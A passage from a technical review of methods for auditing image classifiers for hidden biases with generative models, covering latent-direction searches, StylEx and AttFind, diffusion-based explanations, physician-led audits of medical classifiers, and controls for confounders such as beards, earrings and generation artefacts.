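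For faces, they trained gender classifiers on CelebA and on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) without planting anything, and searched two StyleGANs. They had no known answer to compare with, so they used whichever of age, smiling, eyeglasses and pose changed the classifier's predictions most as a stand-in. In the four combinations of classifier and generator, the cosines between the direction found and this stand-in were 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28. In 512 dimensions, a random direction would average about 0.035 and reach 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Only the 0.28 is good evidence that the search found the stand-in.

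That isn't necessarily a failure, because the search may have found something that affects the predictions more. Its directions changed the predictions by 0.11 to 0.12 per step, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the stand-ins. Searches from three random starts gave similar average cosines with the stand-ins, but directions can be equally far from a stand-in without resembling each other, so an auditor should run several searches and compare the strips directly.

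### Naming the change from a strip of images

The search returns a direction as a list of numbers, and someone has to look at images to learn what it changes. In Li and Xu's user study, ten people named the most noticeable change in each of 80 strips of images, half from Li and Xu's search and half from the Hessian Penalty, without knowing which was which. Participants could also answer that they couldn't tell. For the faces, the searches excluded age, eyeglasses, pose and smiling as known attributes.

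Li and Xu also searched generators of cats, towers, conference rooms and bedrooms, testing classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They left out the penalty for these generators because each makes only one category. The table shows the answers for most of the directions they found.

| Images | Most common answer | Next named answer | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
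| Faces (FFHQ classifier, CelebA generator) | Baldness or hair length, 68% | Lighting, 4% | 12% |
| Faces (FFHQ classifier, FFHQ generator) | Baldness or hair length, 52% | Beard, 12% | 28% |
| Faces (CelebA classifier, CelebA generator) | Age, 42% | Skin tone, 36% | 0% |
| Faces (CelebA classifier, FFHQ generator) | Lighting, 50% | Baldness or hair length, 16% | 6% |
| Towers | Whether it is the Eiffel Tower, 64% | Leaning Tower of Pisa, 16% | 12% |
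| Conference rooms | Layout, 86% | – | 12% |
| Bedrooms | Number of beds, 56% | Layout, 8% | 24% |

For cats, people named the shade of the fur in 92% of the answers. Few auditors would have listed the number of beds or the Eiffel Tower in advance, so the search does produce new ideas. People usually found it harder to name what changed in the Hessian Penalty's strips. For one pair of face models, 72% of the answers were "cannot tell".

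Labelling the images by hand takes little work. The percentages in the study are consistent with fifty answers per direction, which would cost $5 at an assumed ten cents each. By comparison, rating 5,000 random faces to fit directions cost $2,400 in the 2020 study of gender classifiers.

But people can give the same strip several names. In the third row, they were almost evenly split between age and skin tone, so the direction probably changes both, and the strip can't show which of them the classifier responds to. Age was also on the list of attributes that the penalty was supposed to exclude. The name "baldness or hair length" combines two attributes because the same direction changed baldness in men and hair length in women. Li and Xu acknowledge that the lighting direction also changed beards.

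The name someone gives a direction after looking at a strip of images is therefore a hypothesis. To find out whether age or skin tone matters, an auditor would fit a direction for each, generate transects and have people label them. The search reduces the number of attributes to test this way, but doesn't replace the labelled experiment.

As with LANCE's edited photographs, the original label may stop applying somewhere along a strip, and someone can name the change without noticing this. The auditor can also ask whether the first and last images still belong to the original category.

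The original method finds one attribute at a time, and only attributes the generator can produce. A follow-up by Li, Hoogs and Xu, *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, trains a "discoverer" network to find several unknown biases without bias labels, alternating this with training the classifier.

### Naming the region before searching it

The labelling can also come before the search. In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) used existing face-analysis models to divide StyleGAN2's StyleSpace into named subspaces such as "mouth shape", "eye shape" and "lip colour". They then searched each subspace for the edit that most raised a classifier's score.

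To isolate the mouth, for example, they measure how a small step α along a unit direction n changes a quantity h computed from the image, here the pixels that a face parser assigns to the mouth:

$$\lVert h(u + \alpha n) - h(u)\rVert^2 \approx \alpha^2\, n^\top J^\top J\, n$$

where u is the latent vector and the matrix J holds the rates at which h changes with each coordinate of u. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues are directions that change the mouth. A second calculation, for the pixels outside the mouth, finds the directions with eigenvalues near zero, which leave the rest of the face alone. The mouth subspace is what the two sets of directions have in common.

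Other choices of h isolate other properties. Coordinates from a facial landmark detector capture shape, and features from a face recognition model help preserve identity. Li and colleagues calculated most subspaces from only one or two generated faces and reused them on others. Nobody has to label faces for this, but people labelled the data used to train the pretrained models.

The researchers applied the method to a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label. Its score rose with bigger and darker eyes, redder lips, lighter skin, a smaller mouth, a more pointed face and colourful hair. They suspect that this reflects the taste of CelebA's annotators. The subspace's name only indicated where to look, so a person still had to see that the eyes had grown.

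Some edits, especially those based on landmarks, also changed other regions, and the control for the outline of the face transferred poorly to new faces. If an "eye shape" edit also lightens the skin, its name describes only part of the effect. The named subspaces also cover only a small portion of the latent space, so this approach can miss what an open search might find.

### Later searches and machine-made names

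Li and Xu's search needs the classifier's gradients, so it can't be used on most commercial services. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) reports a search that needs only the classifier's outputs and starts from a single image. It finds directions in a diffusion autoencoder's latent space that can flip the classifier's decision across a whole dataset. This suggests that one direction can describe a classifier's general behaviour, but someone still has to interpret that direction.

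Other methods choose from a fixed set of directions. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* is one: *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) approximates the classifier with a linear probe, a linear model with normal w on the features of a large pretrained model. To flip the probe's answer for an image with features z by moving along component v, it adds

$$\delta = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v}\,v$$

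This turns the score wᵀz into its negative in one step, with no search. If wᵀz is 0.6, the step is 2.4 units long when wᵀv is 0.5 and 120 units long when wᵀv is 0.01. Almost any component can flip the probe if the step is long enough, so the flip alone is weak evidence that the classifier uses that component. The auditor should also compare step lengths and check whether the images remain plausible.

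In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) rank the directions in a ready-made dictionary by how much a trained classifier uses them. For each of the top few directions, they generate a counterfactual image that flips the classifier's decision. A teacher then marks which directions are spurious, and the method retrains the classifier not to use those. The directions already have names if the dictionary came from labelled concepts, but still need naming if it came from unsupervised methods.

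A language model can do some of this naming. *LatentExplainer* (2024) shows a multimodal model two image sequences made by moving along the same latent direction, one of them after an initial move along a different direction. The model has to describe the change that both sequences share, which helps exclude details that appear in only one. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) and *SCALEX* (2025) link directions in diffusion models to text prompts, so nobody has to inspect each direction. Both study what a generator has learned, so an auditor would still need to test whether a classifier responds to the named directions.

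*CUBIC* (2025) names concepts that may affect a prediction by working in a space shared by images and text instead of searching a generator. It measures how the presence of a concept shifts the representation of a broad category, then compares that shift with the normal of the classifier's decision boundary. A large shift across the boundary suggests that the concept affects the prediction. The method doesn't need a list of suspected biases or examples of the classifier's mistakes, but a position in the shared space is weaker evidence than a matched pair of images.

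*DEXTER* (2025) produces a written report. It optimises a text prompt until a diffusion model generates images that the classifier assigns strongly to a chosen class, using up to 5,000 steps to collect 50 images. One language model captions the images, and another summarises the captions and lists possible biases. The report can mention attributes that nobody suspected, but it may also describe features that the generator tends to add regardless of the classifier. If every generated plate is on a wooden table, the captions will mention wood even if the classifier doesn't respond to it.

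*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes an agent that tests its own hypotheses. The agent could check this by comparing the scores for plates on wood with those for plates on other surfaces. Its instructions also list kinds of bias to consider, including settings, demographic groups, and technical properties such as lighting and camera angle.

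## Training the generator on the classifier

A search of a fixed generator can find only attributes that appear in its images. This is rarely a problem for hair length, but a classifier of retinal photographs may depend on a few small, bright deposits, and a GAN can produce realistic retinas without them. In *Explaining in Style*, when a generator was trained on retinal photographs without the classifier, its images collapsed into one class, "healthy", so it couldn't show what makes the classifier predict disease.

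The StylEx system includes the target classifier in the generator's training but keeps the classifier fixed. This produces a StyleSpace specific to that classifier, in which some channels control details the classifier uses. An automatic search called AttFind then looks for those channels, and people name what each one changes.

### How the classifier enters the training

StylEx adds an encoder and the target classifier to a StyleGAN2. For each training image x, it works as follows:

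1. The encoder, E, turns the image into a latent vector, w.
2. The classifier, C, processes the same image, and StylEx appends its output, C(x), to w.
3. The generator computes its style values from the combined vector and produces a reconstruction, x′.
4. The discriminator judges whether x′ looks real, and the classifier processes x′ too.

The encoder allows StylEx to edit real photographs, not only random generated images. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

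$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The first two come from StyleGAN2. The adversarial loss rewards images that the discriminator accepts as real, and the regularisation loss encourages latent steps of equal length to change the image by similar amounts. The reconstruction loss keeps x′ close to x:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x' - x\rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert_1$$

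Its three parts measure how much the two images differ in their pixels, in their appearance according to LPIPS (a similarity measure based on a neural network's features), and in the latent vectors that the encoder computes from them.

These losses may still let the generator leave out the deposits. If they cover 0.1% of a retinal photograph, omitting them barely changes the average pixel. The classifier loss makes the omission expensive:

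$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\left[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 90% probability of disease. If it gives the reconstruction 88%, the loss is 0.002. If the deposits are missing and the probability falls to 50%, the loss is 0.51, about 240 times as large. (A later medical study by some of the same researchers prints the two predictions in the opposite order, which would make the second loss 0.37. It also multiplies the reconstruction and classifier losses by 0.1. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two versions.)

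Appending C(x) to w also helps by letting a style channel follow the classifier's output directly, since each style value is a weighted sum of the entries in the combined vector, plus a constant. *Explaining in Style* calls the combination of the appended output and the classifier loss "classifier-specific training".

### AttFind

A trained StylEx generator still has thousands of channels, most of which are irrelevant to the classifier. AttFind selects channels that push images towards a chosen class, such as "dog". It starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class. It uses logits, which are the classifier's scores before it converts them into probabilities.

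1. For every image, raise and lower each channel in turn, and record how much the "dog" logit rises.
2. Average the rise over the images, separately for each channel and direction.
3. Ignore any channel whose average is positive in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent.
4. Keep the channel and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove the images on which this change raised the logit by more than a threshold, since the channel already "explains" them.
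6. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or AttFind has found the required number of channels, M.

According to the paper's text, the search stops when it reaches M channels or runs out of images, whichever comes first. The printed algorithm instead continues while the number of channels is below M *or* images remain, so it stops only when both limits have been reached. The "or" should be "and". As printed, the algorithm would try to average over an empty set if the images ran out early, and it would continue past M channels if some images were never explained.

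Removing the explained images makes the selected channels more varied, but it can hide an attribute the classifier uses. The next table gives made-up logit increases for four cat images and three channels, with a threshold of 1.

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Mouth | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Pupils | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

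AttFind first selects the ears, which explain images 1 and 2. On the other two images, the mouth has no effect and the pupils raise the logit by 1.2, so AttFind selects the pupils and stops. It leaves out the mouth, even though the mouth has a larger average effect than the pupils across all four images. A short list of channels can describe many images, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a complete list of what the classifier depends on. An auditor looking for bias should also keep the averages from the first round, before AttFind removes any images.

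The paper doesn't state the cost in generator passes, but it follows from the loops. With N images and K channels, the first round requires

$$2NK$$

edited images, plus N unedited ones for comparison. The medical study used 1,000 images and a StyleSpace with 5,952 channels, which would make 11.9 million edited images. At an assumed 100 images a second, generating and classifying them would take about 33 hours. As printed, the algorithm repeats the measurements in every round, so ten channels could cost up to ten times as much. This repetition is unnecessary. Each measurement starts from the unedited image, so the result doesn't depend on the channels already chosen, and the program can store it.

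The same measurements can help explain the decision on a single photograph. StylEx can list the channels that matter most for that photograph, or change more channels, one at a time, until the decision flips. In the paper's example, a leaf was classified as sick, and three changes that each had a small effect were together enough to switch the decision to "healthy".

### When the extra training pays

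*Explaining in Style* compared three methods on 1,000 random images in each domain to separate the effect of the training from that of AttFind. The first used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and chose channels by comparing their values between classes, as in *StyleSpace Analysis*. The second applied AttFind to a generator trained without the classifier. The third was the full StylEx method. The table shows the share of images whose classification flipped when each method changed up to ten channels.

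| Classifier | Full StylEx | AttFind without classifier-specific training | Gain from the training (percentage points) | Ordinary generator, channels chosen by class differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 100 | 0.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 47.8 | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 33.0 | 14.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 9.3 | 1.0% |
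| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 0.9 | 16.9% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 0.5 | 14.3% |

For faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from AttFind. The extra training flips the classifier's decision on only five more images in a thousand for gender and nine more for age, and these differences could easily be due to chance. An ordinary face generator already produces glasses, makeup and beards, because they are conspicuous. So an auditor who wants to know whether a gender classifier uses hair length has little reason to train a new generator.

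Training the generator on the classifier makes a large difference for leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the classes can differ in small or local details. For cats and dogs, even the full system flips the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images, because the two animals differ in so many ways, though changing 40 channels flips it on 94%.

An auditor can check whether the extra training is likely to help by running the classifier on some real images and on an ordinary generator's reconstructions of them. If the classifier labels many reconstructions of diseased retinas as healthy, the generator is losing information the classifier uses. If the predictions agree, it is reasonable to try AttFind on the ordinary generator first.

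As with ZOOM, a flipped answer isn't necessarily an error, since turning a sick leaf green should change a leaf classifier's answer. *Explaining in Style* cautions that its edits show what affects the classifier's output, not how likely it is that the true label has changed.

### Naming a channel instead of rating every image

The researchers tested in two studies whether people could recognise what the channels changed. In the first, each participant saw two animations of one channel and chose which of two further animations showed the same channel, so guessing would give a score of 0.5. The study used the top six channels from StylEx and from the ordinary generator, whose channels were chosen by class differences.

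| Classifier | Ordinary generator | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |

StylEx's channels were easier to recognise for faces and animals. The comparison doesn't show whether this comes from the new generator or from AttFind, since the two sets of channels differ in both. There was no such test for retinas, where the training mattered most. A generator that learns from a classifier's gradients could in principle flip the classifier's decisions with patterns that people can't see, so a 100% flip rate needs human confirmation more than the other rates do. The top retinal channels did match known signs of disease, which is somewhat reassuring.

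In the second study, different participants watched four animations of a channel and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top channel of the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". For all but one of StylEx's channels, all the descriptions shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the ordinary generator's channels. The study covered only faces, cats and dogs, which most people can describe without training.

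Naming channels takes far less work than rating images. If ten people each spent a minute on each of ten channels, naming would take 100 minutes, compared with the 416 to 624 hours of crowd work in the 2020 study of gender classifiers. But the name comes from a handful of examples, and nobody checks it on each image. A channel called "glasses" might add glasses to most faces and only darken the eyes of others. It might also add a few wrinkles that no one mentions, because people were asked to name only the most prominent change. The auditor also gets no rating of how large each change looks, so the effects of two channels are hard to compare.

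Computing also uses up some of the money saved on labour. In the medical study, training one StylEx generator took eight days on four of Google's TPU v3 chips, or 768 chip-hours, which would cost $1,536 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The hand labels in the 2020 study cost $6,240, about as much as four generators, but the same labelled images can be used to test any number of classifiers. StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier, a drawback that Luo and colleagues also raise. It is therefore better suited to examining one classifier thoroughly than to comparing many.

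### Asking doctors what changed

In medicine, the people who name the channels have to be specialists. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight predictions from chest X-rays, photographs of the outer eye, and photographs of the retina.

The researchers replaced AttFind's repeated rounds with a simpler rule. They discarded 2,048 channels in the generator's first two layers, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They then raised and lowered each remaining channel by four standard deviations and counted the images whose predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. A channel usually passed if this happened for at least about 10% of the images in both classes, or about 20% in one class. They adjusted these percentages for each classifier until about ten channels passed, so the number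 that passed doesn't indicate how many attributes a classifier uses.

One specialist per field then picked the channels whose effects looked clear, plausible and distinct. A clinician described each change from five animated examples. Social scientists read those notes and added their own. The whole panel, which also included machine learning engineers, discussed the possible reasons. The next table gives some of the results.

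| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reaching into the lens | A known sign of one type of cataract |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | A known sign of heart disease |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | A known association, though hard to separate from cardiovascular disease |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin and eyeliner are both more common in women |
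| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Thinner corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea | Patients who were older and sicker had left the screening programme |

The first two are useful controls, because a method that failed to find them would be hard to trust. The eyeliner is more informative for an audit. Lang and colleagues had trained the classifier to predict sex and age as well as haemoglobin, so they could measure each channel's effect on all three. More eyeliner raised the predicted probability of both low haemoglobin and female sex. This gives the auditor a specific confounder to test, though it doesn't prove that the classifier estimates sex first and then infers haemoglobin from it.

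The explanation of the blood sugar result depended on knowledge of the dataset. Arcus is more common in older people, and measured blood sugar also tends to rise with age, so the doctors expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction, but it lowered it. People who had worked with the dataset knew that the screening programme referred patients with serious eye disease elsewhere, which left healthier patients in the older group. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

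A classifier that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays was less likely to answer "Black" when the collarbone was higher. Collarbones tend to look higher on X-rays taken from front to back, often with a portable machine at the bedside. The panel had expected more of these among Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates. In this dataset, however, front-to-back images made up 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of white patients. The classifier may therefore respond to how a hospital took the X-ray. This explanation came from the dataset's records, though the edited images helped identify which record to check.

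Even a clearly visible change can be described wrongly. According to the paper's results, darker, overexposed X-rays raised the probability of "abnormal", but according to its abstract and discussion, underexposure did. An engineer who wanted to correct the dependence would have to check the images to find out which is right.

The specialists couldn't interpret some of the channels, and the panel only had time to discuss the preselected ones. The published examples therefore probably make the classifiers look more understandable than they are. An effect nobody can name still matters in an audit, because it may come from a scanner or a processing step. Lang and colleagues aimed to examine only classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.) Four of the eight fell short, at 0.70, 0.71,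 0.78 and 0.79. These low AUCs weaken any scientific discovery based on the four classifiers more than they weaken an audit, since an auditor may well want to know what a poor classifier is using.

### Asking doctors about every pair of images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, the preprint of *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues also trained generators on the classifiers under test but didn't rely on named channels. They audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two were in publicly available smartphone apps.

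The researchers' generator takes a photograph and a target score. They trained it to make a realistic image that the classifier gives that score, and to turn that image back into the original. It can change several attributes at once. They made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph and asked two dermatologists to describe every difference between the two.

The dermatologists worked separately and didn't know which version was which or which classifier had guided the edit. For the first 100 image pairs, they typed descriptions in their own words. The researchers grouped these into a list of standard attributes for the remaining pairs and kept a field for anything new. This let the dermatologists report attributes nobody had listed in advance, and it connected each description to a particular pair.

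It also brought back much of the hand labelling. The study used 192 photographs and five classifiers, which makes 960 pairs. At the reported rate of about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, each dermatologist needed about 24 hours. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for specialists, the two dermatologists' labelling would cost $4,800, not counting the time they spent rejecting images with visible flaws. Each combination of classifier and image collection also needed its own generator, and each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one consumer graphics card.

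Darker lesion pigmentation was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it was usually associated with "malignant", as it would be for a dermatologist. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin. Hair around the lesion was usually associated with "benign" in magnified images. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with "malignant", most often for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this change could represent either skin tone or lighting, because the generator may not separate the two.

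The researchers checked one finding without a generator. The dermatologists had often noted that the surrounding skin was pinker in one version of an image than in the other, so the researchers used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 photographs. Pinker images made one classifier's answers more benign and another's more malignant, as the edited pairs had suggested. The check also showed that how often dermatologists note an attribute is a poor measure of how sensitive a classifier is to it. They noted pinkness most often for the classifier modelled on a competition winner, in 42% of its pairs, but another classifier, DeepDerm, responded most to the colour shift, with its score falling by 0.17. Most of the other attributes, such as irregular pigment patterns, can't be checked this way because there is no formula for changing them.

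A generator trained with the classifier can still change features that the classifier doesn't use. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary skin images and then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The classifier's own training images didn't have the dot, so the classifier was unlikely to depend on it. In the original version of their method, the discriminator compares generated images with real ones that get the same score from the classifier. Real images with high scores tended to have the dot, and the generator learned to change the dot too. When the discriminator compared generated images with all real ones, the generator did not change the dot.

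AttFind gives StylEx some protection against this error. A channel that changed only the dot wouldn't affect the classifier, so AttFind wouldn't select it. But AttFind could select a channel that changed the dot and the lesion together, and people would probably name the dot because it is easier to see.

### Diffusion models in place of a new generator

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) criticises StylEx for needing a new GAN for each classifier and a person to name each channel, and introduces DiffEx, which needs neither. A vision-language model generates a list of attributes from a few images in the domain, arranged in levels such as "mouth features", then "beard", then types of beard. Stable Diffusion XL then edits the photographs to add each attribute, and DiffEx ranks the attributes by the classifier's average score on the edited photographs.

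To avoid testing every combination, DiffEx begins with the broad groups and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. It then adds more specific attributes, keeping each only if it raises the score. This saves time, but it can miss a dependence. If one type of beard shifts the classifier's output towards "older" and another shifts it towards "younger", the broad group may have little average effect, and DiffEx could drop it without testing the types separately.

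DiffEx found some plausible biases, such as a collar making a pet more likely to be classified as a dog. But its edits isolate single attributes less well than the lists suggest. Fifty participants rated how well the edits left other attributes unchanged, and the average was 3.2 out of 5 for both faces and birds.

In another study, 35 people chose which of four attributes best explained an edited picture of a bird. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. The comparison favours DiffEx, because participants saw the attribute's name with DiffEx's images but not with StylEx's. Even with the name, people chose a different answer 11.6% of the time, which suggests that some edits didn't clearly show the named attribute.

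DiffEx uses the classifier only to rank finished edits, so it can miss a detail that the language model never listed. Other methods use the classifier to guide the diffusion model as it makes the image. At each noise-removal step, they also push the image towards a higher score for the chosen class. The classifier then influences what appears, as in StylEx, but one diffusion model can serve many classifiers.

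Kazimi and colleagues describe drawbacks of several earlier attempts. One needs a robust classifier, meaning one that is hard to fool with tiny changes to an image, and such classifiers can be difficult to train. Another requires a lot of computing and uses diffusion models that each cover a single kind of image. *SCE-LITE-HQ* uses a general-purpose diffusion model, so it doesn't need a separate one for each kind of image.

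Guidance can replace StylEx's training only if the diffusion model can already generate the relevant detail. If the model has never learned to generate retinal deposits, for example, guidance may produce a meaningless texture that raises the classifier's score. Guided edits can also differ between photographs, whereas a StylEx channel is shared by all of them. An auditor who uses guidance may therefore have to ask people to describe the edits pair by pair, as the dermatologists did.

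## Checking that the result is about the classifier

Suppose a smiling classifier's score rises when an auditor adds makeup to generated faces. Denton and colleagues point out that the classifier may be responding to the makeup or to some other difference between the edited faces and the originals. To tell which, they propose asking people, one attribute at a time, whether they see a difference between each original and its edited version. Averaged over many pairs, the answers should show a large change in makeup and almost none in anything else.

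Some changes that accompany the intended one are legitimate, though. Denton and colleagues accept that hair changes colour along the age direction, because people's hair changes colour as they age, but they count the same change as a fault along the makeup direction. They also warn against reading causes into such changes, because the latent space contains only relationships learned from the training photographs, not a model of causation.

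### Beards that come with longer hair

In the 2020 transects, lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that long-haired men in the training photographs tended to have facial hair, or that their own method introduced the link. Either way, the beard can hide the effect of the hair. Suppose longer hair raises a gender classifier's error on men by 4 percentage points, a beard lowers it by 10, and beards appear in 40% of the edited images. If the effects add, they cancel on average, and the measured error doesn't change.

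| Edited faces | Share | Change in error (points) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beard added | 60% | +4 | +2.4 |
| Beard added | 40% | +4 − 10 = −6 | −2.4 |
| All | 100% | | 0 |

The auditor would measure no effect, although the classifier depends on both attributes. The result also depends on how often the generator produces beards in the edited images. The measured effect would be +3 points if beards appeared in 10% of those images and −3 points if they appeared in 70%.

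An auditor can see the problem in the hand labels, because the average beard rating differs between the short-haired and long-haired versions. The auditor should publish this comparison for every attribute that was supposed to stay fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues charted the attributes in their transects beside those in three photograph collections. Hair length was much better balanced in the transects, but beards and makeup were still unevenly divided between men and women.

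Orthogonalising the hair direction against beards may prevent some of this. The auditor can also discard the pairs in which the beard rating changed, which would recover the 4 points in the example. But the remaining pairs may not be typical, since they contain only faces whose hair the generator can lengthen without adding a beard. A regression that includes beards keeps all the images, but it can't correct for differences within a category. The 2020 regression put "none" and "light" facial hair together, so any effect of added stubble could have remained in the hair coefficient.

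### Earrings that nobody labelled

People had rated the beards, but not the earrings that the generator tended to add to dark-skinned women. In one published example, the man in the starting image already wears an earring, and his female counterpart wears a larger one.

A regression separates two attributes by comparing images that have one without the other. It can't do this for earrings without knowing which images contain them. Any effect of earrings is then added to the effects of the attributes they accompany:

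$$\text{measured effect} = \text{true effect} + \gamma\delta$$

Here γ is the change in error that earrings cause, and δ is the difference between the two groups in the share of images with earrings. Suppose dark skin raises a classifier's error on women by 3 points. Earrings lower the error by 10 points and appear on 30% of the dark-skinned women but none of the light-skinned ones. The measured effect of skin colour is then 3 − 0.3 × 10 = 0. A classifier that ignored both attributes would also give zero, so the regression cannot distinguish the two classifiers. Adding more images of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

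Earrings could therefore have hidden part of any effect of skin colour in the 2020 study. Nobody has reported how often they appeared or how the two classifiers responded to them. The skin-lightening experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues avoids this problem because it changes the brightness of the skin without adding earrings.

The simplest test is to show people random pairs and ask what else changed, without giving them a list. If nobody mentions anything new in 100 pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that noticeable unlisted changes occur in no more than about 3% of pairs. Even if every such change turned a correct answer into an error, together they could account for only about 3 points, so they couldn't explain a 5-point effect. This doesn't cover changes that people miss. If someone names a new attribute, the auditor can have it labelled and add it to the regression.

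### Traces of generation and editing

Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that even subtle artefacts left by the generator can affect a classifier's output. Human ratings of how fake an image looks can't rule these out, because neural networks detect traces that people don't. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, to recreate ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A network trained to tell the real images from the generated ones did so with very high confidence.

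A trace left by the GAN will often cancel out in the comparison if it is equally strong in both images of a pair. It matters more if the edit strengthens it, for example because long hair is harder to generate than short hair. The auditor can check for this by comparing the average fakeness ratings of the two versions, and can include fakeness in the regression.

Random latent steps of the same length as the hair edit are another control. If the hair direction changes the score more than each of 99 random directions does, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 100. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because a random step in a 512-dimensional space hardly moves along any one attribute direction and may barely alter the picture. A harder test uses random steps long enough to change the image as much as the hair edit does, measured by pixels or LPIPS.

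If the audit starts from photographs, the auditor can also use unedited reconstructions as a control, as Prabhu and colleagues did in LANCE. Suppose reconstruction alone lowers the classifier's score by 0.10, and reconstruction plus longer hair lowers it by 0.12. An auditor who compared the edited image with the photograph would attribute the full 0.12 to hair, while one who compared it with the reconstruction would attribute 0.02. Transects have no original photographs, so this control isn't available for them.

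A good control resembles the edit but does not change the attribute. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested four models that score image quality, to which the same controls apply even though they are not classifiers. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. For two of the models, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, both changes lowered the average score. Testing only lightened skin would have shown an apparent preference for darker skin, and testing only darkened skin would have shown the opposite.

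Xu then made the same change in brightness everywhere except the skin. The penalty was 0.81 times the skin edit's for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio was distinguishable from 1. Both models were therefore responding mainly to the alteration, not to skin colour. A control that looks nothing like the edit can mislead the auditor. For LAION-Aesthetics, blurring the photographs produced a penalty about six times as large as the skin edit's, while strong blurring raised PickScore's scores.

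Testers can also measure the distortion in the images directly. When Xu stretched generated images to make bodies wider or narrower, the scores correlated with the amount of distortion (−0.40) but almost not at all with body width (0.004). Without the distortion measurement, the fall in scores could have looked like a bias about body shape.

### Faces the generator draws poorly

A generator trained on a skewed collection of photographs may produce too little variety within some groups. Suppose that, within one group, a classifier errs on 5% of faces with common features and 25% of faces with less common ones. If 30% of the real people in the group have the less common features, the overall error is 11%. If only 10% of the generated faces have them, the audit will measure 7%. Hand labelling can't correct this, because the labels describe only the faces the generator made.

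Face recognition provides indirect evidence of such gaps. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) collected results for recognition models trained on either synthetic or real faces and tested on photographs of four ethnic groups. All the models did best on Caucasian faces. Those trained on synthetic faces typically did worst on African faces, whereas those trained on real photographs did worst on Asian faces. This suggests the synthetic collections represent African faces less well, although the models used synthetic faces for training, not for audits.

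An auditor can look for gaps by reporting the share of images that people rejected in each group. If they reject 30% of the dark-skinned, long-haired men but 10% of everyone else, the generator is worse at producing that combination, and the surviving images may be unusually easy ones. The auditor can also reconstruct real photographs of people with the rarer combinations and see which features disappear. Steering a generator towards an underrepresented group produces more images of that group but may not add the missing variety. When a group fails these checks, the auditor should use a generator trained on more varied photographs or limit the conclusion to the faces that the generator can make.

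### Repeating the test on photographs

The most convincing check is to repeat part of the audit on real images. Skin colour is a good candidate because a formula can change it. Muthukumar and colleagues used two methods. In the simpler one, they found the most common brightness among a face's skin pixels and shifted all the skin pixels by the same amount. The results didn't always look natural, but each took only milliseconds, so they could make many versions. The second method matched the whole distribution of skin brightness to that of another face. The results looked more realistic but took 30 to 60 seconds per image. Both methods changed few decisions. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

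Few attributes are this convenient. Xu gives three conditions for changing an attribute directly in a photograph:

1. The change leaves the rest of the composition alone.
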